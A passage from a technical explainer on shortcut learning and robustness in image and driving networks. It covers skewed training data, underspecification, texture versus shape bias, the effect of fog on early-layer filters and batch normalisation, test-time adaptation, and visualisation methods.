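Two solutions that meet both conditions are a = 1 and b = 0, which uses only the reliable cue, and a = b = 0.5. The second has the smallest possible size, √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71, so the max-margin classifier puts half its weight on a shortcut cue that it does not need. If the shortcut cue flips in use, the hardest majority images score 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and any slightly harder image gets the wrong label. If the hardest images in both groups had size 1, the smallest weights would be a = 1 and b = 0, and the classifier would ignore the shortcut.

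Nagarajan and colleagues found, on digits and small photographs, that the weights needed to separate the classes grow with the number of images. They suspect this is because larger samples contain rarer and harder cases, but did not prove it. They did prove that the weight on the shortcut cue is at least 1 − 2√r, where r is the size of the weights needed for the minority alone divided by the size needed for all images. As the minority shrinks, r approaches 0 and the weight on the shortcut approaches 1.

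Statistical skew comes from stopping training after a finite time, and it occurs even when both groups are equally hard. When all weights start at zero, every image has the same loss, so the first update moves the weights along the average of label times input. If the shortcut cue agrees with the label in a share p of the images, its part of this update is proportional to 2p − 1. With p = 0.9 that is 0.8, compared with 1 for a reliable cue of the same size. Later updates should remove the weight on the shortcut cue, but they are small because the losses are small by then.

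The simplest case, with an exponential loss and both cues of size 1, can be solved by hand. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction p of training images, its weight settles at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.1 for p = 0.9, while the weight on the reliable cue keeps growing with the logarithm of training time. After 1,000 units of time the reliable weight is about 6.4. The classifier then gets every image of the training kind right, but a shortcut cue six times as strong as in training would outweigh the reliable one. Halving the shortcut's weight relative to the reliable cue's takes about 600 times as much training.

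Nagarajan and colleagues built a data set without geometric skew to show that statistical skew also affects neural networks. They made two copies of every image, one in which an added cue agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication leaves the hardest images in each group unchanged, so it added statistical skew but no geometric skew. Networks trained on this unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the cue than networks trained on the balanced one, both on digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

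In another of their experiments, most training photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, and the tint was unrelated to the animal. A ResNet's accuracy still dropped by 20 per cent or more when all the test images were green. The researchers traced the drop to a correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels, which is invisible to the eye. Looking for shortcuts only among visible objects such as trees and grass would miss it.

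The proofs cover linear classifiers. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses nonlinear networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train networks on small batches of data. In its task, the true label depends on two inputs and cannot be determined from either alone. Training prioritizes the shortcut there too.

Shortcut learning is spread across a network's layers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) measures how much each layer contributes to the accuracy lost on clean test images when a network is trained on skewed rather than clean data. Shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut cue, and deep layers mostly by losing the reliable one. Retraining the last layer alone can therefore help only if the earlier layers still encode the reliable cue.

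### Equal scores in training, different behaviour elsewhere

In the table above, weights of 1 and 2 on the tree cue give training-town accuracies of 98.3 and 98.7 per cent. A test on a thousand images could easily miss this difference, but the accuracies differ by 15 points when the tree cue reverses. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks with about the same in-distribution performance. Which network it returns depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random starting weights.

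They distinguish this from structural failure, in which the best network for the training distribution has to use the shortcut. The two-cue example is structural, and so is the case of a network that diagnosed skin lesions by relying on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The marks may have reflected information that the rest of the image lacked, in which case ignoring them would have lowered the network's score. In many vision tasks, however, the object alone determines the label, so a network that ignores the shortcut could score as well as one that uses it, and the training data give no basis for choosing between them.

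D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. The resulting models averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On the most severe level of pixelation in ImageNet-C they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, but the standard deviation under changed brightness was only 0.3 points. The best models on ordinary images were not reliably the best on corrupted ones. For larger models trained on far more data, the standard deviation fell to 0.8 points on pixelation but was 1.9 on reduced contrast.

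The same happened in a medical system close to practical use, with ten networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in their random start in the last stage of training. They agreed closely on images from familiar types of camera, but their accuracy varied more on a camera type missing from training. Codevilla and colleagues' driving networks also varied randomly between runs, mostly in dense traffic. One network passing its test in the training town is therefore weak evidence of how another network trained the same way on the same data will perform.

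### Shortcuts in image classifiers

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected 7,500 unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. They downloaded many pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes, deleted those that a ResNet-50 recognised, and picked clear images by hand from the rest. A network that was not used in the selection recognised about 2 per cent of the chosen photographs. Ordinary classifiers recognise 90 per cent or more of the standard test images for these classes, and the researchers estimate that people recognise about 90 per cent of the 7,500.

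After viewing tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues listed associations that seemed to cause the errors. Classifiers linked snow with shovels, wood with nails, feeders with hummingbirds, leafy branches with capuchin monkeys, and dumpsters with garbage trucks. These links all hold in the world, so they fall under the first origin of spurious correlations above, like waterbirds and water. The list is based on the researchers' impressions and a few heat maps. They did not test the associations experimentally, for example by removing the snow from a picture and keeping the shovel. They also deliberately favoured images that caused errors, so the 2 per cent does not estimate how often shortcuts cause errors on ordinary photographs.

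Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, using cues such as a metal token visible on the scan. It combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate to make reasonably good predictions while learning little about the disease. Testing it on new patients from the original hospitals would not have revealed the problem.

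### Do networks prefer texture to shape?

A shortcut can also be a property of the object itself, such as its texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, argued that convolutional networks (CNNs) recognise an object mainly by its surface, such as fur or skin, while people go by its shape. They made 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and four networks assigned each image to one of 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, a ResNet-50 22.1 per cent, and the other three networks 17 to 43 per cent.

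The training data caused much of this preference for texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape in 81 per cent of cases where shape and texture conflicted. It also withstood most image distortions, though not blur, better than the ordinary network.

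Ordinary training does little to teach shape because a network can do fairly well on ordinary pictures using only small patches. A network that could combine information only within patches of 9×9 pixels had the correct class among its five best guesses for 70.0 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10.0 per cent of the repainted ones.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticised the conflict-image experiment on three grounds. The textures also carried colour and pieces of outline. They covered the background as well as the object, which strengthened the texture signal. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards answering by shape. A network may also follow texture in a conflict image because texture is conspicuous there, even if it depends on other cues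 in ordinary images.

Burgert and colleagues therefore used ordinary images and suppressed one kind of information at a time. They cut the image into a grid of 3×3 or 6×6 patches and shuffled them to destroy overall or local shape, smoothed it with a filter that keeps edges to weaken texture, or removed the colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the results. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that they kept, in per cent:

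| | Overall shape destroyed | Local shape destroyed | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP (transformer version) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. Networks for medical images, however, depended more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

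Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many conflict images are hard to recognise at all. The usual score hides this because it is a ratio, so a network that finds the shape in 8 per cent of images and the texture in 2 per cent gets the same score as one that finds them in 80 and 20 per cent. When convolutional networks could choose among all their labels, they named the shape class of 4 per cent of conflict images and the texture class of 21 per cent.

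The suppression tests have a different weakness. Shuffling patches may destroy more of the image than smoothing does, and then a larger loss of accuracy is weak evidence of what the network depends on. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct for this by measuring how well a fixed set of simple image statistics still separates the categories after the image is altered. The damage is 1 − J(altered)/J(original), where J is the spread of these statistics between categories divided by the spread within them. The paper then compares blur, which removes texture, with a grid distortion that bends shapes, at equal damage. All five convolutional networks tested kept less accuracy under blur, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape.

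This does not settle the dispute either, because blur also harms shape. In a pilot test, blurred images kept only 57 per cent of one measure of contour agreement with the originals. The damage score also depends on the chosen statistics, and Jiang and colleagues changed both the way shape was destroyed and the strength of the comparison. The results do agree that convolutional networks with basic training depend heavily on small local patterns. A repeated patch of fur may be called texture and a short piece of outline local shape, but the name matters less for robustness than whether the pattern keeps its relation to the label. Texture is a sound cue for telling fields from housing in aerial images, and it becomes a shortcut only when the conditions of use break its link to the label. None of these experiments tested that for driving.

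### When an easy cue crowds out the others

A network can also generalise badly because a cue predicts the training labels too well. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) studies this in pathology, where doctors usually look for tumours in tissue stained with dyes. Infrared images of the same tissue record its chemistry in ten bands and should be more informative. Oh and colleagues imaged 51 sections of prostate tissue from 14 patients both ways, cut the images into 9,639 tiles, and trained a ResNet-50 on each version to detect tumours. On new patients, the network trained on stained images classified 83.9 per cent of tiles correctly, and the infrared network 76.4 per cent.

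The infrared images did contain the missing information. A classifier reached 83.2 per cent when trained on imitations of stained images that another network had generated from the infrared ones. The classifier trained directly on the infrared images had failed to use the spatial structure of the tissue. Averaging each tile into a single colour before training lowered its accuracy by less than half a point, but lowered the stained-image network's accuracy by more than 20 points. In tests that disturbed colour, texture and shape in turn, colour accounted for 79 per cent of the infrared network's sensitivity and texture for 1 per cent.

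Oh and colleagues explain this by simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns first. Colour alone is enough to classify 82.6 per cent of the infrared training tiles correctly, so few errors remain from which the network could learn more complex cues. In stained tissue, colour predicts the label less well, so the network has to learn the structure too. To classify the last difficult tiles, the infrared network seems to learn small variations on the colour cue that do not carry over to new patients.

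Colour still gave 76.0 per cent accuracy on new patients, so it is a real sign of disease, not a shortcut. Methods that suppress it therefore discard useful information, which helps explain why the standard remedies did so little. Oh and colleagues tried 19 of them, including methods that suppress easy cues and newer architectures, and the gains ranged from 0.1 to 4.0 points. Adding the imitation stained images as a second input did better, reaching 84.7 per cent.

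With only 14 patients, the accuracies are uncertain by about 4 to 5 points. Pathologists assigned the labels from stained images, which may favour the network trained on such images. Oh and colleagues also point to another infrared study, with a label for every pixel, in which spatial context did help. The result shows how an easy cue can stop a network from learning others, but not how often this happens.

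### Is glare on a wet road a shortcut?

Low sun or headlights leave a bright glare on a wet road, and a driving network may well use it as a cue. Whether this is a mistake depends first on what the network is trained to predict. Glare does not determine where the road goes, so if the engineers recorded most of their rainy drives on a road with many left bends, a link between glare and left steering would be a shortcut caused by how the data was collected.

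It is harder to judge whether glare is a spurious cue for braking. A film of water causes both the glare and the loss of grip, so glare is a reasonable sign that the car needs more distance to stop. The correlation is still spurious in the causal sense. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) describes the usual scientific meaning of the word, that a third variable produces both sides of the correlation. Its example is the link between the tides and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Similarly, changing the glare, for instance with a polarising filter on the camera, would not make the road any less slippery.

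Under the definition that separates core from spurious parts, the same glare is a legitimate cue as long as it adds information about the road's grip in the conditions where the network is used. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 per cent of wet roads and 5 per cent of dry roads show glare. In a town where 30 per cent of the roads a car meets are wet, a road with glare is wet with probability 0.18/(0.18 + 0.035) = 84 per cent. In a desert town where 2 per cent are wet and low sun on polished asphalt produces glare on 20 per cent of dry roads, the probability is 0.012/(0.012 + 0.196) = 6 per cent. Glare is therefore a legitimate cue in the first town but becomes a shortcut when the network moves to the desert town.

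The predictive definition is more useful to engineers, because a driver needs to know whether the road is slippery, not whether glare makes it slippery. To apply this definition, engineers must state the conditions of use before they call a cue legitimate. Even in the rainy town, though, a network that relied only on glare would miss the 40 per cent of wet roads that have none, much as the infrared network missed tumours that colour did not reveal.

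Engineers can test for both faults by changing one thing in an image and comparing the outputs, a method D'Amour and colleagues call contrastive evaluation. For example, they could photograph the same wet road with and without a polarising filter. If the network plans a shorter braking distance when the glare disappears, it is giving too little weight to other signs of water, such as spray and darkened asphalt. If glare on a dry road lengthens the planned distance, the network is treating glare as water, and how much this matters will depend on how often it encounters glare on dry roads.

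## How weather changes the output of the first layers

A network can also fail when the cue it uses is reliable and still in the image. In moderate fog, a person can see the lane lines, and they show the course of the road as reliably as on a clear day. But fog changes the pixel values around the lines, so the first layers may respond to them weakly or not at all.

The standard model of fog treats each pixel as a mixture of light from the scene and airlight, the daylight that the droplets scatter towards the camera:

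```
image = scene × t + airlight × (1 − t)
```

The transmission t is the share of the scene's light that gets through. In clear air, the edge filter described earlier has a sum of 1.2 and an activation of 0.7 on a patch whose columns brighten from 0.4 to 0.8. With an airlight of 0.9 and t = 0.4, the dark side becomes 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.70, and the bright side becomes 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.86. The sum falls to 3 × (0.86 − 0.70) = 0.48, the bias of −0.5 lowers it to −0.02, and the ReLU outputs 0. This is the same activation as for a blank wall, although a person can still see the edge between 0.70 and 0.86.

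The filter's weights add up to zero, so the airlight cancels and the sum in fog is 1.2 × t, where t is the transmission. The activation is zero once t falls below 0.5/1.2 = 0.42. Transmission falls exponentially with distance d, as t = exp(−βd). If visibility is 100 m, defined as the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains, β is about 0.03 per metre and t reaches 0.42 at about 29 m. The filter would therefore detect a lane line just ahead of the car but miss the same line farther away.

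Adding the same amount to every pixel value does not cause this harm, because the filter responds only to differences between pixels. Dimming that halves every pixel value also halves those differences, so the sum drops to 0.6 and the activation drops from 0.7 to 0.1.

Rain, falling snow and sensor noise cause the opposite fault by adding fine detail that activates edge filters where the scene has no edges. If a snow streak of brightness 1.0 covers the right-hand column of a grey patch of brightness 0.6, the filter's sum is 3 × (1.0 − 0.6) = 1.2, the same as for the original edge. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each pixel gives the sum a standard deviation of 0.1 × √6 ≈ 0.24. On a blank surface, the response exceeds zero at about 2 per cent of positions, which produces about 350 false edges in a feature map of 17,028 activations. Doubling the noise raises the proportion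 to about 15 per cent.

### Batch normalisation in fog

Many convolutional networks rescale each channel between the filter's sum and the ReLU, a step called batch normalisation. It subtracts a mean μ from the response x and divides by a standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale and shift:

```
z = (x − μ) / σ
output = scale × z + shift
```

During training, the network computes μ and σ from the current batch of images. Afterwards, it uses stored values averaged over the training images.

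Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 0.7 and a stored deviation of 0.2. In clear weather, a typical response of 0.7 is normalized to 0. In the fog above, the same edge gives −0.02, which is normalized to (−0.02 − 0.7)/0.2 = −3.6. With a scale and shift of 1, the channel's output after the ReLU would be 1 in clear weather and 0 in fog. A channel that responds to overall brightness outputs much more than usual in fog, because airlight has brightened the image. The next layer adds up these channels with weights that fit their clear-weather proportions, so its sums no longer match its stored means, and the error carries into later layers.

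If the fog is equally thick everywhere in the image, normalising with the mean and deviation of the foggy responses undoes this change exactly. Let s be the filter's sum in clear air, with a mean of 1.2 and a deviation of 0.2. The response is s − 0.5 in clear air and 0.4s − 0.5 in fog, so the foggy responses have a mean of −0.02 and a deviation of 0.08. An edge with s = 1.4 gives 0.9 in clear air, which the stored statistics normalise to (0.9 − 0.7)/0.2 = 1. In fog the same edge gives 0.06, which the new statistics also normalise to (0.06 + 0.02)/0.08 = 1. This works because normalisation comes before the ReLU, which would otherwise have set the negative responses to zero and erased the differences between them.

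Real fog is harder to correct because transmission varies with distance, so a single mean and standard deviation per channel cannot be right for both the near and the far road. Dividing by 0.08 instead of 0.2 also magnifies any camera noise 2.5 times.

### Re-estimating the stored statistics

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues tested this repair on ImageNet-C in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020). They kept every learned weight of a ResNet-50 and replaced only the means and variances in its batch normalisation layers with values from the corrupted images, without using any labels. Accuracy rose from 39.2 to 50.7 per cent, and the mean corruption error fell from 76.7 to 62.2. Corruption error fell in all 25 network designs they tried, typically by about 10 points.

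The 50.7 per cent required all 50,000 images with the same corruption at the same severity. For smaller samples, Schneider and colleagues mixed the old and new statistics:

```
mean used = N/(N + n) × stored mean + n/(N + n) × new mean
```

Here n is the number of new images, and N sets how much weight the stored values keep. Eight images were enough for 48.6 per cent accuracy. Even a single image, with N = 16, which gives its own statistics a weight of 1/17, reduced the corruption error from 76.7 to 71.4. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) independently found a similar rise in accuracy, from 39.2 to 48.7 per cent.

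These results are good evidence that part of the failure lies in the scaling of signals. The filters were the same before and after the repair, so they must still have responded usefully to the corrupted images. The ResNet-50 scores about 76 per cent on clean images, so the repair recovered 11.5 of the 37 points lost to corruption. Schneider and colleagues conclude that changes in means and variances explain most of the loss, which seems too strong for this network. Some of the remaining loss may be impossible to repair, because the most severe corruptions destroy information.

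The experiment also does not show that the fault begins in the first layers, because Schneider and colleagues replaced the statistics throughout the network. When they compared clean and corrupted statistics layer by layer, they found the largest differences in early and late layers that shrink the feature maps. Retraining one block at a time is a more direct test of where the fault begins.

Pre-training on a very large collection of pictures removed the benefit of new statistics. New statistics lowered the corruption error of a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. The same design, pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, scored 51.7 before and 51.6 after, and a larger version became slightly worse. The Instagram collection probably contains many blurred, dim and hazy pictures, so the model's stored statistics and learned weights already allow for them.

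### Adaptation during use

A car driving in fog can supply the method with a stream of unlabelled images of that fog, but consecutive frames also show the same scene. On an empty road, asphalt fills much of the image, so the mean of an edge channel is low in any weather. Normalising with that mean would amplify the faint texture of the asphalt in the same way that it is meant to amplify a faint lane line in fog.

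Since 2020, research on test-time adaptation has tried to make the method usable on such streams. Many methods also adjust the scale and shift of each normalisation layer to make the network's predictions more confident. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) found that one of these, Tent, degraded severely on a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation when given fewer than eight images at a time. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, calls reliance on batch size unrealistic and describes methods that combine the statistics of a single image with a running average. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) presents a method that works from one image at a time and changes only the scales and shifts. *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) instead adds new layers and adapts those, and found that also updating the normalisation layers helped only as the batch grew.

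The speed of adaptation matters too, because a camera delivers images at a fixed rate. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) count an image as a failure if the network has no time to process it because it is still adapting. If adaptation lets the network process only half the images, it is worthwhile only if accuracy on those is more than double that of the unadapted network. They compared nine methods on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions under 16 kinds of time limit. The method that most often won without a time limit lost in 211 of the 240 comparisons. A published gain in accuracy on foggy images is therefore a poor guide to the gain on a moving car.

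### Networks without stored means

Some networks normalise without stored statistics. Group normalisation computes the mean and deviation from groups of channels within the current image. Transformers, which cut the image into patches and combine information across them, usually use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and deviation from the channels at each patch. Their first layer usually applies patch-sized filters with no ReLU directly after them, so fog weakens the response there without cutting it off at zero.

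An outdated stored mean cannot affect either design, but both can still fail in bad weather. Schneider and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with group normalisation and measured a corruption error of 72.4, which was better than the ordinary network's 76.7 but much worse than the 62.2 that the ordinary network reached with new statistics. One likely reason is that group normalisation rescales several channels together. If fog weakens an edge channel and strengthens a brightness channel in the same group, a shared mean and deviation cannot restore the balance between them, but separate values for each channel can.

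*Adapt in the Wild* found that group-normalised and layer-normalised networks adapt stably at small batch sizes, where batch-normalised ones break down. *Mint* (2025) tested which parts of a transformer are worth adapting, using small photographs with artificial corruptions. Updating the scales and shifts of all the layer normalisations gave 71.0 per cent accuracy. Updating only the first layer, which turns patches into numbers, gave 63.6 per cent, about the same as updating only the last block (63.4). This result, though from one transformer, counts against treating corruption as a fault of the early layers alone.

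### The frequency account of corruptions

The effects on a single edge filter suggest a general rule for which corruptions harm which networks. Any image is a sum of waves, where low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and high-frequency waves carry fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) subtracted each original image from its corrupted version and analysed the frequencies in the difference. Fog and reduced contrast change mostly low frequencies, while noise changes high frequencies much more.

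The fog model helps explain the first of these results. The change to a pixel is (1 − t) × (airlight − scene), which is a constant minus a faded copy of the scene. Natural images consist mostly of slow variation, so the change does too.

Yin and colleagues then trained networks on CIFAR-10 in different ways. One saw random noise in its training images, one received images through a filter that removes high frequencies, and one through a filter that removes low frequencies. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five severities:

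| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise | High frequencies removed | Low frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| Brighter | 94.9 | 92.4 | 90.0 | 92.8 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 69.2 | 78.1 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 74.5 | 53.7 |

Increased brightness lowered the ordinary network's accuracy only slightly, as expected from the arithmetic of the edge filter. Training with noise raised accuracy on noisy images by 25 points but lowered it by 18 points in fog and 25 points at reduced contrast. A network trained to ignore fine detail relies more on gradual variation across the image, so a driving network trained with noise may steer better with a grainy night camera and worse in fog. On ImageNet, removing low frequencies raised accuracy in fog from 57.2 to 64.6 per cent, probably because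 it removed much of the haze and left the edges.

The account clearly fails for fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images overlaid with random noise that had the same average frequency profile as fog, and its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74.3 to 46.3 per cent. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, which carry most of the content of natural images. Another reason may be that the noise adds cloudy patterns to a scene at full contrast, while fog weakens the scene itself, so the task for an edge filter is different.

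Later work also found limits to preferring low frequencies. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) trained networks to be sensitive to chosen frequencies. A low-frequency preference helped most against blur, while sensitivity to a broad range helped against weather. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied networks trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex. Across these networks and their controls, reliance on a band of middle frequencies had a rank correlation of 0.98 with adversarial robustness. But when the researchers pushed networks towards that band directly, robustness did not improve and sometimes fell. Pushing them towards low frequencies brought only modest gains. These tests used adversarial changes, not weather, but they show that even a near-perfect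 correlation can fail to predict the result of an intervention.

### Changing the first layer directly

If the first layer's response to fine detail makes a network fragile, changing that layer's filters should make the network more robust. Wang, Wu and colleagues tried this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). They had noticed that adversarially trained networks have smoother first-layer filters, in which neighbouring weights are similar. They therefore smoothed the filters of an ordinary network, without retraining it, by adding to each weight ρ times each of its eight neighbours.

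With ρ = 1, an edge filter with columns of −1, 0 and +1 keeps its shape but becomes six times as large. A filter with columns of 1, −2 and 1, which responds to thin lines, becomes zero everywhere. Smoothing therefore removes the thin-line signal and magnifies the edge signal, but the later layers were trained on the original mixture.

At that setting, accuracy on clean images fell from 85.6 to 63.1 per cent. Accuracy under a simple adversarial attack rose from 10.7 to 17.1 per cent, compared with 43.5 per cent for a network trained against such attacks. The first layer affects robustness, but smooth filters account for only a small part of the gain from adversarial training. Wang and colleagues note that smooth filters don't always make a network robust. They did not test fog, rain or snow.

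Dapello, Marques and colleagues, in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, replaced the first block altogether in 2020. Their front end has fixed filters for edges and stripes, with sizes, orientations and frequencies drawn from measurements of the primary visual cortex in monkeys. It also adds random noise to each activation, with a variance equal to the activation, as in real neurons. Everything after the front end learns from ImageNet in the usual way. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 in per cent:

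| Test images | Ordinary first block | Fixed front end |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.6 | 71.7 |
| ImageNet-C corruptions | 38.8 | 40.0 |
| Adversarial changes | 16.4 | 51.1 |

The front end's large gain is against adversarial changes, while its average gain on corruptions is 1.2 points. Dapello and colleagues list noise, blur and digital effects as the categories that improved, but not weather. When they removed the random noise from the front end, adversarial accuracy fell by 30.6 points but accuracy on corruptions rose by 1.5. When they removed the high-frequency filters instead, accuracy on corruptions rose by 1.9 points and accuracy on clean images fell by 4.7. A change to the first layer can therefore improve one kind of robustness while reducing another.

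The mixture of filters matters somewhat. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) repeated the comparison on a smaller data set and found that drawing the filters' properties evenly from their range, instead of in the proportions found in the brain, reduced robustness to corruptions by 8.7 per cent in relative terms.

A successor comes closer to addressing the fog problem. In *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) add a stage modelled on the retina and the brain's first relay station for vision. It subtracts the image's average brightness from each pixel and divides the result by that average, applies filters that compare each spot with its surroundings, and then divides each filter response by a local estimate of contrast plus a constant.

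The last step divides each filter's response by the local contrast plus a constant. This normalisation needs no stored statistics and adjusts separately to near and far parts of a scene. As a simplified example, let the local contrast equal the filter's own response and let the constant be 0.1. If fog reduces the response to an edge from 1.2 to 0.48, the normalised response falls from 1.2/1.3 = 0.92 to 0.48/0.58 = 0.83, a drop of 10 per cent instead of 60. The constant prevents the division from turning tiny variations in a blank wall into strong edges.

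Piper and colleagues report a gain of 9.3 per cent over the ordinary network on a combined score for corruptions, adversarial changes and changes of style such as sketches and cartoons. This score does not show how much of the gain came from images with fog or from the contrast step.

### Hidden lane lines and new scenery

Adjusting the first layers cannot help when weather removes the cue itself. Snow on the road covers the lane lines, so a network has to steer by something else, such as the edges of the ploughed track. Maanpää, Taher and colleagues recorded 28 hours of driving in Finland, 52 per cent of it in winter conditions, for *Multimodal End-to-End Learning for Autonomous Steering in Adverse Road and Weather Conditions* (2020). On test drives that included snow-covered roads, the steering error was 7.18 degrees with a camera alone and 7.33 degrees with a laser range sensor alone.

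Using both sensors lowered the error to 6.75 degrees, and to 6.00 when a second network computed a weight for each channel from the current input. This network can turn down channels that are unreliable in the current weather, though Maanpää and colleagues point out that it might also influence the steering directly. The tests also cover wet and gravel roads, so the average error does not show how much the second sensor helped on snow.

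New scenery causes a different problem, because it can leave the early statistics almost unchanged. The mean and deviation of a channel are computed over all positions in the image, so they contain no information about where things are. If the tree cue reverses, as in the earlier example of trees along the bends, the edge filters produce much the same activations at different positions. The mean and deviation stay the same, so re-estimating them would not fix the failure. Making the predictions more confident would not help either, since the classifier in that example was already almost certain of the wrong answer.

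The CARLA results fit this difference between weather and place. The imitation-learning network's success rate fell far more in the new town than in new weather, and Wenzel and colleagues could repair a loss from weather by changing only the perception half of their system. But the new town's textures also affect early layers, so we cannot tell from the success rates alone how much of the loss there came from shortcuts.

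Schneider and colleagues found a similar divide among photographs. With new statistics, the error stayed above 99 per cent on the unaltered pictures that Hendrycks and colleagues chose for their difficulty. On ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects in unusual poses and settings, it fell only from 78.2 to 76.0 per cent. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the main problem there is the features the networks learned to use.

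The inference is plausible but not conclusive, because re-estimating the statistics also fails when conditions vary from image to image. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the ImageNet-C corruptions together, it lowered the error only from 61.1 to 60.9 per cent, although it had helped greatly when the same images were sorted by corruption. If an engineer re-estimates the statistics on images from one steady fog and the steering improves, the filters still pick up useful signals. If the steering does not improve, the cause may be a shortcut, a lane line that has vanished from the image, or fog that varies too much for a single mean and standard deviation per channel.

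## How early-layer activations are turned into pictures

Re-estimating the stored statistics shows whether the steering improves, but not what the fog did to the signals in the first layers. To find out, engineers look at the activations themselves. A single filter produces thousands of them for each image, so engineers turn the numbers into pictures. The literature uses four kinds of picture, often under overlapping names:

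| Picture | Made from | Shows |
|---|---|---|
| Filter weights | One filter, no input image | The pattern that the filter responds to |
| Activation map | One input image and one layer | Where in the image the layer responds, and how strongly |
| Heat map | One input image and the network's output | Which regions influenced the output, according to the method |
| Synthesised image | One unit and an optimisation procedure | An input that excites the unit strongly |

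### What the four pictures contain

If −1 is drawn as black, 0 as grey and +1 as white, the edge filter from the earlier examples becomes a small square with a black left column and a white right column. This picture of the weights is the same in fog and sunshine, because weather changes the activations but not the weights. The method works directly only in the first layer, where the weights for red, green and blue combine into a colour. A second-layer filter often has weights for dozens of channels, too many for an ordinary colour image to display.

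An activation map depends on the input. For a photograph of a road, the edge filter's map is bright wherever a dark area meets a lighter one on its right, as at the left border of a painted line, and black on plain asphalt. However, later layers do not necessarily use a strong response.

Heat maps are meant to show what the output depends on. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes their purpose as finding where in the image a prediction comes from. A saliency map displays, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM applies the same idea to the feature maps of a late layer. It gives each channel a weight, the average effect on the output y of a small change in the channel's activations, and adds up the weighted maps:

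```
weight_k = average over positions of ∂y / ∂(activation of channel k)
heat map = ReLU( sum over k of weight_k × feature map_k )
```

A channel with no effect on the output gets a weight of 0 and does not appear in the heat map, even if its activation map is bright. If the output y is a steering angle, the ReLU also removes every region that pushes the angle down, so the heat map shows only the regions that favor steering to one side.

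Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, showed that the part of an image that most strongly activates a feature map may not be the part that most affects the classifier's output. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the activation of the strongest feature map in the fifth layer and the classifier's output. In a picture of a car, the strongest map responded to lettering on the car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel.

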